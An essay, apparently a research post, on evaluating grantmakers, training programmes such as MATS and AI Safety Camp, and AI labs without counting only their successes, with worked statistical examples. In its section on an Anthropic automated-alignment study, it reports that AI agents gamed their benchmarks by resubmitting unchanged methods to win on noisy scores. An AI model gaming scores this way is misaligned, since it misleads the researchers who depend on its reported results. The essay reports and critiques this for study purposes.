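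For each new grant, the funder should record what it expects to happen, by when, and what would probably happen without the money. For example, FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, made in July and August 2026, estimates each project's chance of success at several levels of funding, including none. For the research group Forethought, success means that by December 2028 at least two official documents from governments or leading AI companies cite its new work as a basis for action. If a project has a 12% chance of success without a grant and 15% with one, the grant's expected contribution is three percentage points.

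Each project will receive only one level of funding, so nobody can directly check the three-point difference for a single project. Strict criteria can also miss real influence, because governments and companies often use outside work without citing it. FutureSearch lowered many of its estimates for that reason. The forecasts are still much harder to reinterpret afterwards than a general hope that a project will do well.

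The funder should also label the grants it intends as long shots. Suppose it labels ten of its 30 grants this way and expects most of the other 20 to succeed. If 12 of those 20 fail, it can't later excuse them as long shots.

Choosing grants for review purely at random works badly when hits matter most. If ten of 327 grants were hits, a random sample of 30 would have about a 38% chance of missing all of them. An outside reviewer should therefore examine every success the funder claims, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows how ordinary grants turned out, and may reveal harm or successes the funder overlooked.

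The reviewer can then compare total value with total spending. In this invented example, a fund has made 300 grants and claims six hits, and the reviewer samples 30 of the other 294.

| | Cost | Value the fund claims | Value after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six claimed hits | $0.5 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| Other 294 grants | $11.5 million | None stated | $7.4 million |
| Staff and review | $1.2 million | – | – |
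| Total | $13.2 million | $60 million | $27.4 million |

The value credited to the fund for its hits falls to $20 million because other funders deserve some of the credit. The grants in the random sample were worth $25,000 each on average, which gives about $7.4 million for all 294. The fund appears to have produced $120 of value per dollar when judged by its list of successes, but only about $2 per dollar across everything it spent. If a single hit accounts for $12 million of the total, the return without it is about $1.20 per dollar, and the reviewer should report both overall figures.

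Harmful grants belong in the total as negative values. Richardson worried that the Epoch AI grant, which paid for work on a new test of AI abilities, might help companies make AI more powerful. Others would count more powerful AI as neutral or good, so a reviewer could calculate the total under each assumption.

The reviewer can also follow up rejected applicants to learn what the money changed. The Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants at an acceptance rate of 37.4%, so it rejected roughly 550 applications. Comparing all the grantees with all the rejected applicants would overstate the effect of the grants, because stronger applicants tend to do better with or without one. It is fairer to compare grantees and rejected applicants who were close to the borderline, as some studies of research funding do. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes such cases in fictionalised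 form, so the fund evidently knows which applications were borderline.

Suppose 12 of 40 narrowly accepted applicants produce useful research, and 9 of 40 narrowly rejected applicants do. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −12 to 27 points, so the fund would need to combine several years of cases. The comparison also covers only borderline grants, which may be much less valuable than the fund's best ones.

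A donor who can't commission any of this can still do a small version of Sempere's review. Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish enough about their grants for the donor to pick 20 at random. An hour of searching on each should show which ones produced something visible, and the donor can then ask the funder what happened to the rest.

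## Evaluate labs and research programmes by more than their successes

A funder can list the grants it has made, so a donor can sample them. Universities, training programmes and AI companies rarely offer a comparable list. They are known for their successes, such as alumni who founded organisations or a system that solved a famous problem. Even genuine successes can be a poor guide to what the next student, donor or customer will get.

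### Separate luck, recruitment and a real effect

An institution may have successes because it made many attempts and a few went well by luck, because it recruited people who would have succeeded anywhere, or because it made its people better. Usually all three contribute.

Suppose a research institute hires 100 young scientists, and 12 of them make an important discovery within ten years. Across the field, 5 in 100 do. If the institute's scientists were no better than average, the chance that 12 or more would make one is about 0.4%. But among 200 such institutes, there is a 58% chance that at least one will do this well by luck, and that institute will become famous.

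Comparing the institute's past success rate with that of its next 100 hires helps show how much of the result was luck. Comparing those hires with candidates it narrowly rejected helps show how much was recruitment, because the rejected candidates were nearly as promising but never worked there. If 10 of the next 100 hires make discoveries, and so do 8 of 100 narrowly rejected candidates, this suggests that the hires' success owes more to recruitment than to working at the institute.

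| Part of the original 12 discoveries | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What 100 average scientists would have made | 5 | The average for the field |
| Recruitment | 3 | Narrowly rejected candidates made 8, which is 3 above the average |
| Real effect of the institute | 2 | The next hires made 10, which is 2 more than the rejected candidates |
| Luck | 2 | The original group made 12, which is 2 more than the next hires |

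A student deciding whether to accept a place should count only the institute's real effect, about 2 extra discoveries per 100 people. An employer hiring the institute's scientists also benefits from its recruitment, and can expect 10 discoveries per 100 people instead of 5.

In practice, an evaluator would need many more people to be sure of any effect, because with groups of 100, the 95% interval for the difference between 10 and 8 runs from about −6 to 10. Early luck can also attract better recruits, just as it brings venture capital firms better deals. A second successful group makes pure luck unlikely, but a lucky start may still be why the institute attracted good recruits.

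### Find people who could have gone either way

Graduates of elite colleges tend to earn more, but these colleges also choose students who were likely to do well anyway. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) uses a version of an older method that compares people who applied to similar colleges but attended different ones. For men, the apparent earnings advantage of a more selective college disappeared in this comparison.

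A similar problem arises with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that gives biomedical scientists long-term support and wide freedom. Its scientists publish a lot of influential work, but they were already very successful when it chose them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared them with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder, which reviewed its grants more often and was less forgiving of failure.

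According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog, the researchers tracked the work of 73 life scientists whom Hughes supported in 1993, 1994 or 1995 through 2006. They compared these scientists with two groups, 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 scientists with MERIT funding, which the NIH awards to highly promising projects.

The researchers gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the Hughes scientists, then compared how much each group's results changed. Suppose the Hughes scientists went from 2 highly cited papers a year to 3, while similar NIH scientists went from 2 to 2.5. The estimated effect would be 0.5 papers a year, because the Hughes scientists would probably have gained the other 0.5 anyway.

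Azoulay and colleagues found that the Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison scientists and moved into newer lines of research. The blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the Hughes model would work as well beyond a small elite.

Luck is an unlikely explanation because the researchers compared whole groups, not just the most famous Hughes scientists. Recruitment is harder to rule out, because weighting can adjust only for differences the researchers measured, such as earlier publications, and the Hughes selectors may have noticed promise that didn't appear in the data. Even if the effect is real, part of it could come from the prestige of the appointment.

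### Compare applicants on either side of a funding line

Funders often score applications and fund those above a cutoff. An applicant just above the cutoff is usually about as good as one just below it, since a slightly kinder reviewer could have reversed their positions. If their careers then diverge, the grant is probably the reason.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt made this comparison for a large Dutch programme in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018). The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the line received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* adds that the winners were 1.5 times as likely to have become full professors.

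One reason is that many of the losers stopped entering. About 60% of the winners entered later contests, compared with 40% of those who had just missed out. If entrants from both groups had then done equally well, the winners would have received 1.5 times as much money. They received twice as much, so their entrants must also have got about a third more each on average. The researchers found that reviewers judged earlier winners more favourably.

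A funder that cites its grantees' professorships and later grants as proof that it can spot talent is therefore partly describing the effects of its own award. But comparing all winners with all rejected applicants exaggerates those effects. In 14 programmes at six other funders in Europe and North America, 26% of early-career winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of rejected applicants. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the overall 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants.

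### Account for the people who quit

Winning a grant may help a career without improving the research. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who fell just above and just below the funding line when they applied for a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. The researchers counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

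Among scientists who stayed active in the NIH system, the losers seemed to do better than the winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the winners', and the two groups published about the same number of papers per person. But one near miss raised the chance of leaving the system permanently by about 12.6 percentage points, so the comparison leaves out a larger share of the losers.

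Losing those extra people can't explain the whole gap. Even if none of them would have written a hit, removing them would raise the hit rate only from 13.3% to about 15.2%. Wang and colleagues also removed enough weak performers from the winning group to equalize the two groups' departure rates. The losers who remained were still ahead, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved their work.

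This test can fail if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose each group starts with 50 weaker scientists, whose papers are hits 5% of the time, and 50 stronger ones, whose papers are hits 21% of the time. Everyone publishes equally often, and the grant decision doesn't change anyone's ability.

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 15 weaker and 15 stronger | 42 weaker |
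| Hit rate of those who stay | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| Hit rate after removing 12 more weaker scientists from the first group | 14.7% | 18.8% |

Both groups now have 58 people. Rejection hasn't improved anyone, but the losers still look better because the weaker ones can't afford to stay without a grant, while winners can stay whatever their ability.

Wang and colleagues found no measurable difference before the grant decision between the winners and losers who stayed, which counts against selection as the explanation. But the data from the six other funders support it. Losers who reapplied to those funders also had more heavily cited papers than winners who reapplied, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted all the original applicants. The losers who reapplied also tended to have higher citation rates before they were turned down. Those funders' systems differ from the NIH's,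 but selection now seems the likelier explanation for most of the pattern.

### When a training programme cites its alumni

Training programmes in AI safety also tend to count the people who stayed. The best known is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In an unsigned working analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. It made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 others.

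A companion analysis covers a late-2025 survey of MATS alumni. In each group of respondents that MATS tabulates, between 83% and 100% worked at an AI safety organisation. Only 123 people answered, while the programme counts 446 fellows over four years. According to the analysis, the respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni, and their answers give an upper bound on the programme's impact. It includes no comparison with rejected applicants.

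*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes an earlier survey, which 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes answered. Suppose 80% of the people who answer a survey with that response rate work in AI safety. The true share of all alumni could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the others do, to 91%, if they all do. A programme can narrow this range with little effort by looking up the remaining alumni online.

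The 2025 survey is more useful for understanding how the programme helps. The most common single answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference together had 75. These three advantages help the person who has them, but if an organisation would otherwise have hired another good applicant, they changed who got the job more than how much research got done.

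AI Safety Camp, which has volunteers work together on projects for a few months, had 405 applications for its tenth edition. In a fundraising appeal, it credits its alumni with founding 10 organisations and taking 43 jobs in AI safety. The organisers say these are only the positions they know about, so the true number may be higher. But judging the programme also requires knowing how many people took part, since 43 jobs would be an excellent result for 100 participants and a much weaker one for 1,000.

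The appeal also lists 11 projects that went on to receive grants, worth $1.4 million in total. Two of the projects received about 65% of the money, and one of the camp's organisers appears to lead one of those two. Not all of the 43 jobs are successes by the camp's own standards, since the organisers consider working at OpenAI harmful on balance and are seriously concerned about jobs at its competitors.

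Some successes appear in the records of both MATS and AI Safety Camp. MATS names Apollo Research among the organisations its alumni co-founded, and AI Safety Camp counts two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees. Each programme may have helped, but a donor who adds the two lists will count some people twice.

Alumni's accounts can indicate a more modest effect. One person in the appeal guesses that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later, which is a believable benefit but much smaller than a whole career.

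MATS already has a good comparison group for a better test, the applicants who narrowly missed a place, because chance probably plays a large part in who gets in near the cutoff. MATS's analysis finds that application information explains only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the year. A coding test that helped predict who got in didn't predict those ratings at all. This evidence comes only from people MATS accepted, so applications may do better at ruling out the weakest candidates.

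Suppose MATS follows the last 60 people it accepted and 60 from the waiting list who never got a place. Two years later, 80% of the first group and 65% of the second work in AI safety. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 31. If a second year of applicants doubled both groups and the rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between about 4 and 26. MATS would need to track everyone, including those who had left the field, or it would repeat the problem in the NIH study.

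### How many attempts lie behind a lab's best result?

AI companies announce solved problems more often than failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. The company had not said how many, or what the failures cost. The article called for choosing a set of open problems in advance and counting every failure.

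Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A computer program checked the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems.

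| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The rest | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved the two problems from the official test every time, so those successes weren't luck. The other three depended on larger budgets and probably on luck. A company that reported only the cheapest success on each problem could truthfully say that five solutions had cost $1,586, or about $320 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem, although some of that money paid for solving the same problems again.

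The right figure depends on who is using it. Epoch AI reported the extra attempts because a solution to one of these problems interests mathematicians however someone obtained it. A proof can be correct even if 172 other attempts failed. But a mathematician with $300 to spend on a similar problem needs the success rate from the official test, about 3%.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This is strong evidence of progress, but the difference between 2 solved problems and 17 doesn't measure how much AI improved. The 2 came from one model with one attempt per problem, while the 17 include work by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts.

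### Was the best method tested again?

A benchmark score, unlike a proof, can be high partly by luck. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in other AI models. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods of retraining a small model, saw how each method scored on several benchmarks, and tried again.

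A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raises a model's benchmark result from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. Anthropic reported that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

For each behaviour, the automated researchers' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it "biased upwards", so they also used other tests.

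| Test | Part it played in choosing a method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks the agents were trying to improve | Ranked all the methods | The best score is inflated |
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | Chose among the leading methods for further tests | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours |
| Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour | None | The chosen method beat the untrained model in almost every comparison |

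The Petri results are the cleanest evidence because the researchers didn't use them to choose anything. The hidden benchmark is a fair test of the top-ranked method because that method earned its rank on other benchmarks. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, but part of that evidence comes from the hidden benchmark, which the researchers had used in choosing them. The fresh tests are good evidence that the methods work, but they don't confirm the 85% figure.

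The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, or about four for each. They had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. If all the scores had come from the same bell curve, we would expect the best of 150 to be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only 1.0.

Some of that advantage is real, as with a larger field of forecasting bots, and only the part that comes from noisy scoring would disappear on a second test. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would add about 8 points to the best score among 150 equally good methods, far less than the gap between 20% and 85%. The humans had only one try, which is therefore a better objection than luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

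Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

A second experiment in the same paper had no separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. But Petri was also the measure that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 results. A new set of audits would show how much of that score can be reproduced.

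### Does a successful research direction prove its backers right?

Counting attempts is harder when the success is a whole field. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was a small research area in 2017 and now has teams at leading AI companies. Its early supporters can reasonably feel vindicated, but anyone deciding whether to trust their next choice should also consider what else they could have supported.

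Other researchers at the time were working on mathematical theories of ideal reasoning, ways to infer people's goals from their behaviour, training AI on human preferences, having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and making systems resistant to misleading inputs. If each of these six directions had an independent 20% chance of becoming prominent, there was a 74% chance that at least one would. The supporters of any direction that did would look farsighted, even if all six groups had chosen equally well. A funder that supported all six would almost certainly have backed any winner.

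Training on human preferences could also be considered the winning research direction, alongside interpretability. It became a standard way to make chatbots useful, and Chen and colleagues note that one model, Llama 2-Chat, used over 1.4 million human comparisons. People who choose the measure of success now can favour preference training by choosing commercial use, or interpretability by choosing a better understanding of models.

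Another reason later popularity is weak evidence of merit is that early money and papers may attract more work to a direction, whether or not it was the best choice, much as early grants attract later ones. When the automated researchers worked on power-seeking behaviour, 95% of their methods used preference training. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, they combined ordinary safety training with an interpretability technique. Chen and colleagues attribute such choices largely to what dominates the published literature.

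Some of the work would also have happened without the early supporters. By 2013, academics were already publishing ways to visualise what neural networks respond to, and companies have commercial reasons to find out why their products fail. If interpretability would otherwise have reached its present state two years later, its early supporters deserve credit for speeding it up by two years. That could still be very valuable if AI advances quickly during that time.

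The supporters' other choices are better evidence of their judgement. Someone who put most of a budget into interpretability in 2017 made a riskier prediction than someone who gave it 5% and spread the rest over ten other directions. A single success may owe a lot to luck, as with a forecaster known for one bold call. Recording expectations in advance would help here, as it does with grants, if the funder also records them for the directions it turns down.

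### When a few successes are enough

Karnofsky's case for accepting many failures also applies to programmes, as AI Safety Camp's costs show. The organisers asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects and expected to have at least $21,000 left over from earlier camps. That makes about $2,600 per project, without stipends for participants. Suppose 34 projects achieve nothing and one leads to an organisation that does $1 million worth of good. If there was a 90% chance that someone would have founded the organisation anyway, the camp's expected contribution is $100,000, slightly more than the total cost of $91,000.

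A more expensive programme needs larger or more frequent successes. MATS offers each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so 120 places cost over $3.2 million before housing, travel and staff. It would need 33 successes like the camp's in each round to cover that amount. One unusually important success could also cover it, such as a safety technique worth $50 million, even if there was only a 7% chance that the technique would never have existed without the programme.

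This defence works best when others can verify the success independently, as with a computer-checked proof, and when the programme reports what all its attempts cost. It justifies past spending more easily than future spending. If the 35-project camp has had one such success in ten editions, it has recovered only about a tenth of its costs. To fund another, a donor would need to believe that the smaller projects also did some good, or that the next large success will come sooner.
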